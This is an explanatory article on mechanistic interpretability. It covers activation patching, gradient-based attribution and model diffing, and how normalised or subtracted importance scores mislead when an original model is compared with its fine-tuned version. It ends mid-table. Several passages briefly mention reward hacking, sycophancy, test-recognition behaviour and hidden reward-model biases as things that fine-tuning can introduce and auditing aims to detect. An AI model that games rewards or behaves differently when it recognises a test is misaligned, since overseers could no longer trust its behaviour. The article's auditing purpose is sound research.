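# Artifacts of Normalised and Relative Importance Scores When Comparing Two Models' Internals

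## What an importance score measures and what a comparison of two models asks

An importance score is a number for how much one part of a neural network affects a chosen output on chosen prompts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use these scores to find the parts behind a given behaviour. They also use them to compare an original model with a version that has been fine-tuned (trained further, usually on narrower data), quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight) or pruned (stripped of some of its weights). To do this, they score every part of both models and subtract one set of scores from the other. Whether the largest differences show where the model changed depends on what the score measures, which is much narrower than the usual meaning of "importance".

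### The parts that complete a sentence

Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the park. John gave the ball to", a competent language model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses it as one of six test cases for methods that score a network's parts.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard picture in full. In this picture, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a shared channel that holds one vector for each position in the prompt. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

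Attention heads move information between positions. If "John" occurs twice in a sentence, for example, a head can carry that fact to the end, where the model uses it. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers apply a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. Because heads and MLP layers both add their outputs to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and all of those outputs.

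A last matrix, the unembedding, converts that final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the name prompt, the natural output to measure is the logit difference *D*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If *D* is 4, the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of a component that only detects that a name should come next.

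### Activation patching

To find out which components produce the preference for "Mary", researchers need a second prompt on which the preference disappears. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Nothing now favours Mary over John, and *D* falls to about zero. Activation patching, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, then takes three runs:

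1. In the clean run, the model processes the John prompt, and the researcher stores the activation of each component, meaning the vector that it outputs.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Sally prompt, and the researcher records *D*.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Sally prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes.

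The patching effect is the output *D* in the patched run minus *D* in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda divide it by the difference in *D* between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If *D* is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the component scores 0.75. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component.

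One can also do the reverse, placing a corrupted activation into the clean run and taking the fall in *D* as the score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the restoring version denoising. Noising tests whether the behaviour needs the activation, while denoising tests whether the activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. They stress that the two are not symmetric, and a component can score high on one and zero on the other.

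In both directions, the score depends on the difference between the two prompts. A component that does the same thing on the John prompt and the Sally prompt, such as recognising English, scores zero no matter how badly the model would fail without it.

### Cheaper scores

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, which is a manageable number of runs. There are far more connections between components. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 of them, so researchers want shortcuts that avoid a separate run for each one.

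Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces the experiment with a gradient:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx (a_c - a'_c)\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c$ and $a'_c$ are the component's activations in the clean and corrupted runs, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The formula estimates the noising effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to connections and scored all of them with only two forward passes and one backward pass. But the formula treats the network as linear around one point, so the estimate is inaccurate where the response is nonlinear.

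Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, is the remedy that Hanna and colleagues propose. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial D\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

The connection runs from component *u* to component *v*. Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_v$ is the input of *v*, and *e* and *e′* are the starting vectors of the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough.

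Direct logit attribution involves no intervention and no second prompt. It uses the additive structure of the stream to split *D* into the amounts that each component writes to it directly:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})\cdot a_c}{s}$$

The two *w* vectors are the unembedding directions of the two names, $a_c$ is the component's output at the last position, and *s* is the scale that the model's final normalisation step applies on that run. A head that affects the logits only through a later MLP layer scores zero on this measure.

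These methods can produce very different scores. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, a related method that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, and the two sets of scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. A comparison that used one method for the original model and the other for the changed model would show large differences even if the two models were identical.

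A high score also doesn't mean that a component is specialised for the task. Li and Subramani switched off the heads and MLP layers that EAP-IG ranked highest for a task, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they switched off the top components for other tasks. The same MLP layers ranked high for nearly every task. If such a layer's score changes after fine-tuning on medical text, for example, that alone is weak evidence that the change is related to medicine.

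### Model diffing

The study of how two related models differ internally is called model diffing. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program so that a reviewer need not reread all of it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group, in 2018. An early public description appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post by Evan Hubinger about the ideas of Olah, who led the team. The post defines model diffing as a systematic comparison of models at the level of "high-level concepts and abstractions", and suggests that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training. Olah replied that the post was a fairly accurate account of his views.

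The safety case for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is that fine-tuning may introduce bad behaviour through a small set of changes. Barez and colleagues note that reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) and sycophancy often arise during fine-tuning, after the first stage of training. Lindsey and colleagues hope, based on several studies, that fine-tuning changes little and leaves most of the model as it was. If so, inspecting those changes would be a much smaller task than inspecting the whole model.

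An auditor can also compare two models without knowing what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that such a comparison might have flagged the sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. They also note that Anthropic applied model diffing to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour that depends on recognising a test emerged during training. Such help is welcome because auditing is hard. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an exercise in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases in a reward model, and some failed after tens of researcher-hours.

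### Four claims about a changed component

The statement that fine-tuning "changed" a head can mean any of the following:

- The head's weights changed.
- Its activations changed on the chosen prompts.
- Its importance for the chosen output changed.
- Its change caused the change in the model's behaviour.

An auditor usually wants the last, but an importance comparison supplies the third, and readers easily confuse the two. A toy model shows how much they differ.

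Suppose a model completes the name prompt using only three components. Let *x* be 1 on the John prompt, where the giver's name repeats an earlier one, and 0 on the Sally prompt. Head A writes *x* into the stream. Head B, a weaker duplicate, writes 0.75*x*. An MLP layer, M, takes the larger of the two numbers and multiplies it by 4 to produce *D*, which is 4 on the John prompt and 0 on the Sally prompt. If we put A's corrupted activation into the clean run, *D* drops only to 3, because M then uses B's 0.75. The noising score of A is therefore 4 − 3 = 1.

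Suppose fine-tuning this model on arithmetic gives A a weight that responds to digits. The name prompts contain no digits, so although A's weights have changed, its activations on these prompts are exactly the same as before, and everything else is also unchanged.

Suppose instead that A starts writing a constant 2 into a second direction of the stream that neither M nor the unembedding uses. On the John prompt, the length of A's output vector more than doubles, from 1 to about 2.24. A comparison of activations would show a large change in A, but A's importance score is still 1.

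Now leave A alone altogether. Let fine-tuning switch B off and raise M's multiplier from 4 to 5. On the John prompt *D* rises from 4 to 5, and the scores in the original and changed models come out as follows:

| Component | What fine-tuning did | Noising score | Denoising score | Direct logit attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | nothing | 1 → 5 | 4 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Head B | switched it off | 0 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
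| MLP layer M | raised its multiplier | 4 → 5 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 5 |

A's noising score changed the most, although A is the only component that fine-tuning did not touch. The score rose fivefold because A's backup disappeared. B lost its function entirely, but its score did not change. Dividing each noising score by its model's total gives an even odder result, since M's share falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

Swapping parts between the two models shows that M alone caused the change in behaviour. If we put the original A or the original B into the changed model, *D* stays at 5. If we put the original M back instead, *D* returns to 4.

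The subtractions in the table are correct. A did become more important, in the sense that the changed model fails without it and the original did not. But this is because the rest of the model changed, so the increase isn't evidence that A itself did. Activations need the same caution, because a head with unchanged weights will produce different activations if its input from an earlier layer changes.

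Real networks have the structure that produces the result in the toy case. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" in the name-completion task, which take over when a researcher disables one of the heads that normally supplies the name. They cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Importance can also shift between components while behaviour stays the same. Barez and colleagues report that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. They also warn that a feature (a direction in activation space that stands for a concept) that appears only in a fine-tuned model, such as one for "confessing previous faults", may play no causal part in what that model does.

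Even a real change in behaviour may be the wrong one to measure. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes a test on a Qwen model fine-tuned to give harmful advice. Two comparison methods found the harmful advice, but they also found real side effects of the training. For example, the original model's explanations were more clearly structured. An importance comparison on prompts that reward clear structure would correctly locate the components behind that side effect but miss the harmful advice.

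### The steps of a comparison

Studies differ in detail, and few include every step, but a comparison of a fine-tuned, quantised or pruned model with its original typically runs in this order:

1. Choose prompts and an output measure that mean the same thing for both models, and measure the noise floor, the size of difference that appears when nothing relevant has changed.
2. Score each component in each model, by patching or by a gradient estimate.
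3. Decide how to treat negative scores, whether to count gains of importance as well as losses, and where to put the cut-off for a component that matters.
4. Divide the scores by a total, if the two models' outputs differ in scale, and subtract.
5. Look for a pattern across depth, such as larger differences in late layers than in early ones.
6. Compare learned features as well as components, often with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features that researchers train jointly on the activations of both models.
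7. Exchange activations or weights between the two models, and see whether the behaviour moves with them.

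## Matching the prompts, the output measure and the noise level

Subtracting one importance score from another isolates a change in the model only if everything else that affects the scores is the same, including the prompts, the corruption, the token positions, the output measure and the settings of the scoring method. Even then, the difference means little until the researcher knows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

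### Prompts, corruptions and positions

Patching detects only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the corruption determines which components can score at all. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a prompt like the one about Mary and John in the park. If Mary gives instead of John, the answer changes from "Mary" to "John", which changes both the name and its position in the sentence. If the names at the start also swap places, the answer is still "John", but it is again the first name, so a component that tracks only position scores zero.

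The choice of corruption has large effects. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy the answer to the output when they corrupted the second mention of the giver's name. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every technique found all three. They also found that, on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", adding random noise to the landmark's token vectors gave a peak in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers two to five times higher than swapping in another landmark did. Anyone who used noise for the original model and swaps for the changed one would report a large loss of importance in those layers, even if the models were identical.

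The wording of the prompts can also affect the comparison. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied circuits, the sets of high-scoring components or connections that researchers take to carry out a task. It tested GPT-2 small on sentences whose next verb must agree with a singular or plural noun, built from many templates. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with the circuits for the other. If two models receive different templates, differences between their scores may therefore come from the templates rather than the models.

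This is hard to avoid when the changed model is a chat model, because users normally reach it through a chat template, a fixed set of markers around each message. The template itself affects behaviour. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports results for six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent and calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1 per cent. Adding the template raised accuracy by a further 1.1 per cent and calibration error by a further 2.74 per cent.

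The template also shifts every token position and changes the last token, which is where researchers often read the scores. A sensible design is to run both models on plain prompts, then run the chat model again with the template. The difference between the chat model's two runs is the effect of the template. Positions should be matched by role, such as "the second mention of John", rather than by count.

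### A change in confidence alone

Suppose fine-tuning multiplies every final logit by 1.5, for example by enlarging the gain of the last normalisation step. No head or MLP layer has changed, and every prompt gets the same top answer as before, because multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of the logits. In the toy model with heads A and B and MLP layer M, the logit difference *D* rises from 4 to 6 on the John prompt and stays at 0 on the Sally prompt. Every logit-difference effect rises by half, so noising A now lowers *D* by 1.5 instead of 1, and noising M lowers it by 6 instead of 4.

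The multiplication affects other output measures differently. The table gives the noising scores of A and M before and after it, for a vocabulary that contains only the two names.

| Output measure | Head A | MLP layer M |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 → 1.5 | 4 → 6 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.029 → 0.009 | 0.482 → 0.498 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | 0.030 → 0.009 | 0.675 → 0.691 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0.012 → 0.005 | 0.603 → 0.676 |
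| Logit difference, divided by the clean–corrupted gap | 0.25 → 0.25 | 1 → 1 |

Head A appears to become half again as important when measured by logit difference, but about 70 per cent less important when measured by probability. The measures disagree because the same change in logit difference moves probability less when the model is nearly certain. Noising A lowers the original model's probability from 98.2 to 95.3 per cent, but the more confident model's only from 99.8 to 98.9. Log-probability has the same problem. In an extreme example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising the probability from 99 to 99.9999 per cent changes the log-probability by only 0.01. The log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), change by 9.2. The logit difference behaves like the log-odds because it equals the log-odds between the two names, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out.

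Heimersheim and Nanda add that most patching effects are roughly additive in logits. Probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and understates them elsewhere. Accuracy is even worse, because a large effect doesn't change it unless the top answer changes.

Measuring effects in probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. A head that works against the right name scored −0.022, just short of their cut-off of about −0.027, so they detected it only with the logit difference. If the changed model gives the right name even less probability on corrupted prompts, a head like this could reach the cut-off in the original model and miss it in the changed one, even if the head itself is the same.

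KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution moves, so it can be used for any task. But it also counts changes unrelated to the two names, and it measures each model against that model's own clean output. Wu and colleagues also got infinite values for Pythia-160M because rounding had set some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero.

Dividing by the clean–corrupted gap, as in the last row of the table, removes the artifact, but it would also remove a real change. If fine-tuning had raised M's multiplier from 4 to 6 without rescaling the final logits, every number in the table would be the same. Distinguishing a more confident model from a stronger mechanism therefore requires other prompts, because a general increase in confidence affects unrelated tasks too. One can fit a temperature, a single number that divides all the logits, so that the changed model's confidence on unrelated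 text matches the original's, and then score the changed model again with its logits rescaled.

Such shifts in confidence occur in practice. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), rescaling the yes/no logits of two large models left their answers unchanged, but a higher temperature made one of them, Gemma-31B, noticeably better calibrated. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, like a lower temperature, makes the output distribution less spread out. The size of the effect varied between models, so the correction must be fitted separately for each pair. It would be safest to report the logit difference both raw and divided by the gap, with a second measure as a check.

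### When one model fails the task

Dividing by the gap works only while the gap is large. If compression leaves the changed model with a *D* of 0.1 on the John prompt, an effect of 0.05 becomes half of the gap. If the model starts to prefer the wrong name, the gap can turn negative, and every score changes sign. Wu and colleagues met this problem when they used a relative error, where 0 is perfect, to measure how well a circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour. On one prompt, the error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger circuit. Such large errors came mostly from prompts on which the full model's own gap was close to zero, and the absolute errors on those prompts tended to be small.

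The researcher must also decide which answer to score. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models the same arithmetic problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent with digits, 36.4 in English, 17.9 in Spanish and 6.8 in Italian. They argue that scoring the correct answer in Italian would locate the components that would produce that answer rather than those the model actually uses.

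They therefore scored the models' own answers. They paired each problem, such as "44 + 22 =", with a sign-flipped version, "44 − 22 =", and recorded the model's answer to each. The output measure is the preference for the first answer over the second:

$$m(z) = \log P(\hat{y}\mid z) - \log P(\hat{y}'\mid z), \qquad M(z) = \frac{m(z) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the original and the flipped problem, *ŷ* and *ŷ′* are the model's answers to them, and *z* is whichever prompt the model is reading. *M* is 1 on the original and 0 on the flipped problem, which puts formats with different levels of confidence on one scale. The analysis excluded pairs with identical answers, which leave no preference to trace, and pairs whose prompts had different numbers of tokens.

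They used attribution patching to score each MLP neuron at the last position, and took the top 1 per cent on digit problems as the "numeric circuit". They compared it with the circuits for words using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and accuracy was also highest in English and lowest in Italian. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the Italian correlation of 0.47 was not significant. When they used real patching on individual problems, the model was more likely to solve those on which the numeric circuit had more effect in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format.

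So own-answer scores can be informative even where a model mostly fails, but whether the answers are right still matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues built one numeric circuit from solved problems and another from failed ones. The correlation between success and how strongly a word problem engaged the circuit was 0.30 to 0.38 for the first circuit and −0.05 to 0.11 for the second. The first circuit came from 1,600 problems and the second from 400, so noise may explain part of the difference.

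The choice of which answer to score affects a comparison of two models. If the original model answers 66 and the changed one answers 56, scoring each model's own answer describes how the models produce two different outputs. The difference between those scores can't show that a component for correct addition became weaker. Scoring 66 in both models keeps the output the same, but in the changed model it measures support for an answer that the model doesn't give.

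The cleanest solution is to separate the prompts that both models solve from those that only one solves. On the first group, the two choices are the same. But that group excludes the prompts on which accuracy changed, so finding no difference there doesn't show that the mechanism is unchanged.

### Measuring the noise floor

Running the same model twice on the same prompts gives a difference of almost exactly zero, so it doesn't show how large a difference chance can produce. To find the noise floor, the researcher has to vary something that shouldn't matter.

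The simplest test splits the prompts at random into two halves, scores the original model on each half and subtracts. If a component's effect has a standard deviation of σ across *N* prompts, its average scores on the two halves will typically differ by about 2σ/√*N*. That is a cautious estimate. When both models see the same *N* prompts, much of the variation cancels, and the chance difference between their averages is about

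$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{N}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' effects across prompts, and both have the same σ. If ρ is 0.8, this is less than a third of the split-half figure. It is therefore better to subtract the scores prompt by prompt and then resample the differences.

Resampling usually means bootstrapping, or drawing many new sets of prompts from the existing ones, with repeats allowed and each set the same size as the original. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 such sets for each of three models and three tasks, and extracted a circuit from each set. Two circuits for the same model and task had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.790 with new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 with paraphrases. Part of the gap may come from the bootstrap itself, since a redrawn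 set contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts.

The figure for paraphrases also looks much better than the near-zero overlap between groups of templates, but Wu and colleagues measured that overlap on circuits for single prompts, and Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement task. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 under the bootstrap for calling a circuit stable. Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version were about equally unstable, so a comparison of the two would include noise from both models.

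The same procedure works for corruptions. One can replace "Sally" with other names and measure how much the scores change. Méloux and colleagues instead corrupted prompts with random noise and varied its strength. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the noise strength and were most variable at about 0.2.

The choice of settings can also change the circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task about completing a range of years, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit from the seven combinations tested was 0.086. On the name task, another combination gave an overlap of 0.071. However, the name-task circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so they are weak evidence about circuits that work. A researcher comparing two models should change each setting for both models at once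 and check whether the difference between them keeps its sign.

These tests can show that two particular sets of weights differ, but not that the content of the fine-tuning data caused the difference, because any further training changes the weights. Testing the cause requires a comparison with another further-trained model, which the researcher can make by repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed or by training for equally long on unrelated text. Two checkpoints (saved stages of one training run) can also provide the comparison if they behave alike.

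Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. For each prompt, they measured the share of its circuit made up of components that recurred in at least 95 per cent of prompts. Across their six tasks, this share peaked at 44 to 67 per cent within the first 32 billion tokens. For addition, it later fell to between 7 and 19 per cent, although accuracy stayed near chance for most of the run. Scores can therefore change a lot while behaviour barely changes, at least while the model can't do the task.

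### How large a difference is credible

Li and Subramani's main experiment covers five models, including two base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each of six tasks, they scored 1,000 prompts with EAP-IG and relevance patching, using the log-probability of the correct answer. They defined each prompt's circuit as its top 10 per cent of components, and the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of a single prompt's circuit, but 3.9 per cent when they scored individual MLP neurons instead. A list of neurons that "gained importance" on a handful of prompts would therefore mostly reflect the choice of prompts.

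Neurons, however, are more specific to a task. Switching off a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than switching off those of other tasks. Heads and MLP layers give more repeatable results but showed almost no such gap. To link a changed head to medicine, for example, a researcher should also score unrelated tasks and attribute to medicine only the part of the change that exceeds the change on those tasks.

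The scoring method also limits what a comparison can show, because different methods can select different circuits. For the same task, the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits overlapped less (Jaccard index 0.23) than the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks (0.56). Li and Subramani measured how much more accuracy a model loses without its task circuit than without a random set of components of the same size, as a fraction of its normal accuracy. With relevance patching, the average was 0.07 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.21 for its instruction-tuned version, a threefold increase. The result was similar, 0.09 and 0.23, when they switched components off by replacing activations with averages instead of zeros. But with EAP-IG, the two models scored 0.49 and 0.51, so the increase depends on the circuits that relevance patching selects and cannot be attributed to instruction tuning in general.

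Llama-3.2-3B has a total of 700 heads and MLP layers. If each has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the noise threshold by accident, about 35 will appear to have changed when none has. One remedy is to record the largest chance difference across all components in each resample, and to accept only differences above the 95th percentile of those maxima. The smaller differences still matter for any total, because if a researcher adds up only the losses, noise that should cancel will produce an apparent loss.

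## Estimating effects with gradients

Exact patching is practical for heads and layers but takes too much compute for smaller parts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore use attribution patching to estimate effects at that level of detail. Some of the error in these estimates is systematic, so adding more prompts doesn't remove it, and it can be larger in one model than in the other.

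### Why the errors may not cancel

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean prompt and $\delta$ the change that the patch makes to it. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of that activation, with everything downstream recomputed. The true effect of the patch is $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, and a Taylor expansion around $a$ splits it into three terms:

$$\Delta = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi$$

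The first term is the attribution-patching estimate, $\hat\Delta$. In the second, $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, and $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ is the curvature along the patch, or how quickly the slope changes as the activation starts to move. $\Phi$ is a remainder. The error is therefore half the curvature plus the remainder:

$$E = \Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi$$

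Zhang and Wang (2026) analyse the error this way in *When Attribution Patching Lies* and show that the remainder is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ bounds how fast the curvature changes along the path. If a patch doubles in size, the curvature term grows fourfold and the bound on the remainder grows eightfold.

Now subtract the original model's estimate (*o*) from the changed model's (*c*):

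$$\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_o = (\Delta_c - \Delta_o) + (E_o - E_c)$$

The errors in the two models' gradient estimates cancel only if both models' outputs curve in the same way as the activation moves from its original to its patched value. Even a large error does no harm if both models share it. But after light fine-tuning, the true difference between the models' effects may be tiny, so even a small difference between their errors can exceed it.

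Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer in both models, and the output measure is a probability, the sigmoid of that logit. In the original model the logit is 1, so removing the component lowers the logit to −1 and the probability by 0.462. The sigmoid's slope at 1 is 0.197, and multiplying it by the component's contribution of 2 gives an estimate of 0.393. The changed model is more confident, with a logit of 5. Removing the component there lowers the probability by 0.041, but the estimate is 0.013.

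The component contributes the same amount to the logit in both models. Its true effect on the probability falls about 11-fold because of the choice of output measure. The gradient estimate of that effect falls about 30-fold. The additional drop of nearly threefold comes from the gradient approximation and would not appear with exact patching.

Measuring the logit would make the estimate exact in this example, because the component contributes directly to the logit. Most components affect the logit through further nonlinear steps, so a better output measure helps only a little. For 128 neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the estimate's error was 40.9 per cent when the output measure was probability, 38.9 per cent when it was the logit difference and 33.3 per cent when it was the raw logit.

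### Weak matches and missed components

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for the connections of a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates matched the exact effects poorly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. When they moved the worst-estimated connections gradually from their clean to their corrupted activations, the output rose steeply and then flattened, so the initial slope overestimated the total effect, whereas in the sigmoid example it underestimates it. The direction of the error depends on the shape of the curve, so no fixed factor can correct it.

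Yet the same estimates recovered known circuits better than an established patching-based search on two of three tasks. This is possible because finding a circuit requires only a rough ranking of the largest scores, whereas subtracting two models' scores requires their sizes to be right.

Kramár and colleagues then identified two ways in which an important component can get an estimate near zero, one of which is saturation. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector at each position, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. If one weight is already close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat and its gradient is close to zero, even though the patch would change the weight a lot.

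When two models are compared, saturation can make the estimated effect of a patch fall from one model to the other even though the true effect rises. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, so that its weight on the first is a sigmoid of the gap between their scores. On the clean prompt the gap is 2 in the original model and 8 in the changed one, and the patch takes it to −2 in both. The patch therefore lowers the attention weight by 0.76 in the original model and 0.88 in the changed one, but the gradient estimates of these drops are 0.42 and 0.003.

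The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This finds more of the missed components, but the average no longer shows whether a component helps or hurts.

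AtP\* is a good way to shortlist components. Kramár and colleagues judged it by how little compute it takes to find the components with the largest effects, assuming researchers would then measure those effects exactly by patching. They say they offer no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones, so their results can't justify subtracting one model's AtP\* scores from another's.

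### The LayerNorm test

One suspected source of the errors was LayerNorm, which rescales the residual-stream vector before it enters each head or MLP layer. Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced the variable scale with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements so that it could adapt. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy with LayerNorm in place for the same number of training steps.

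They then patched the residual stream of GPT-2 Small on 480 name-completion prompts. Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. The summed error per layer was slightly higher than in the control, by 0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Removing LayerNorm did improve direct logit attribution, whose average error relative to deleting a head's direct contribution was 49 per cent in the original model, 58 per cent in the control and zero without LayerNorm.

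Attribution patching gave very similar results in the original model and the control, which is an ordinary fine-tuned version of it. This suggests that the method's errors may cancel when a model is compared with its fine-tuned version. But the control was fine-tuned for only 300 steps on general web text, and a specialised or heavily compressed model may differ much more from its original. The method's accuracy does vary between unrelated models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applied attribution patching and exact patching to two robot-control models, and the estimates closely tracked the exact results in only one of them.

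### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the response of the whole downstream network. Correcting a neuron's estimate with the curvature of its own activation function raised errors to above 750 per cent. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04).

They therefore measure the full curvature and compare it with the estimate:

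$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

If this reliability score is far below 1, the missing curvature term is small compared with the estimate. If the score is near 1, the curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. In the sigmoid example, the score is 0.46 at a logit of 1 and 0.99 at a logit of 5, while the actual errors are 0.18 and 2.06 times the estimates. The score ranks the two cases correctly but gets the sizes of the errors wrong because it leaves out the remainder.

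On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much. On other sets of components, it flagged 7 to 19 per cent. This is a good tradeoff for screening, because a false alarm only adds an unnecessary exact patch.

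Adding the same quantity, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, to the estimate can also correct it. The Hessian is too large to write out, but the correction requires only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, which is found by taking the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ and differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

The median error for attention heads fell from 4.1 to 1.1 per cent in Pythia-410M and from 7.4 to 0.8 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. For whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 45.6 to 15.7 per cent. For neurons in Pythia-410M scored before their activation function, it fell from 35.2 to 11.7 per cent. Zhang and Wang also scored these neurons after the activation function, where the error started at only 4.3 per cent. An exact patch has the same effect at either point, so scoring neurons after the activation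 function avoids most of the error without extra work.

Median errors make the estimates look more accurate because most components have little effect, so the next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the patch into five parts and remeasures the slope and curvature at the start of each. The method in the last column averages ten gradients along each head's own path from clean to corrupted.

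| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Gradients along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
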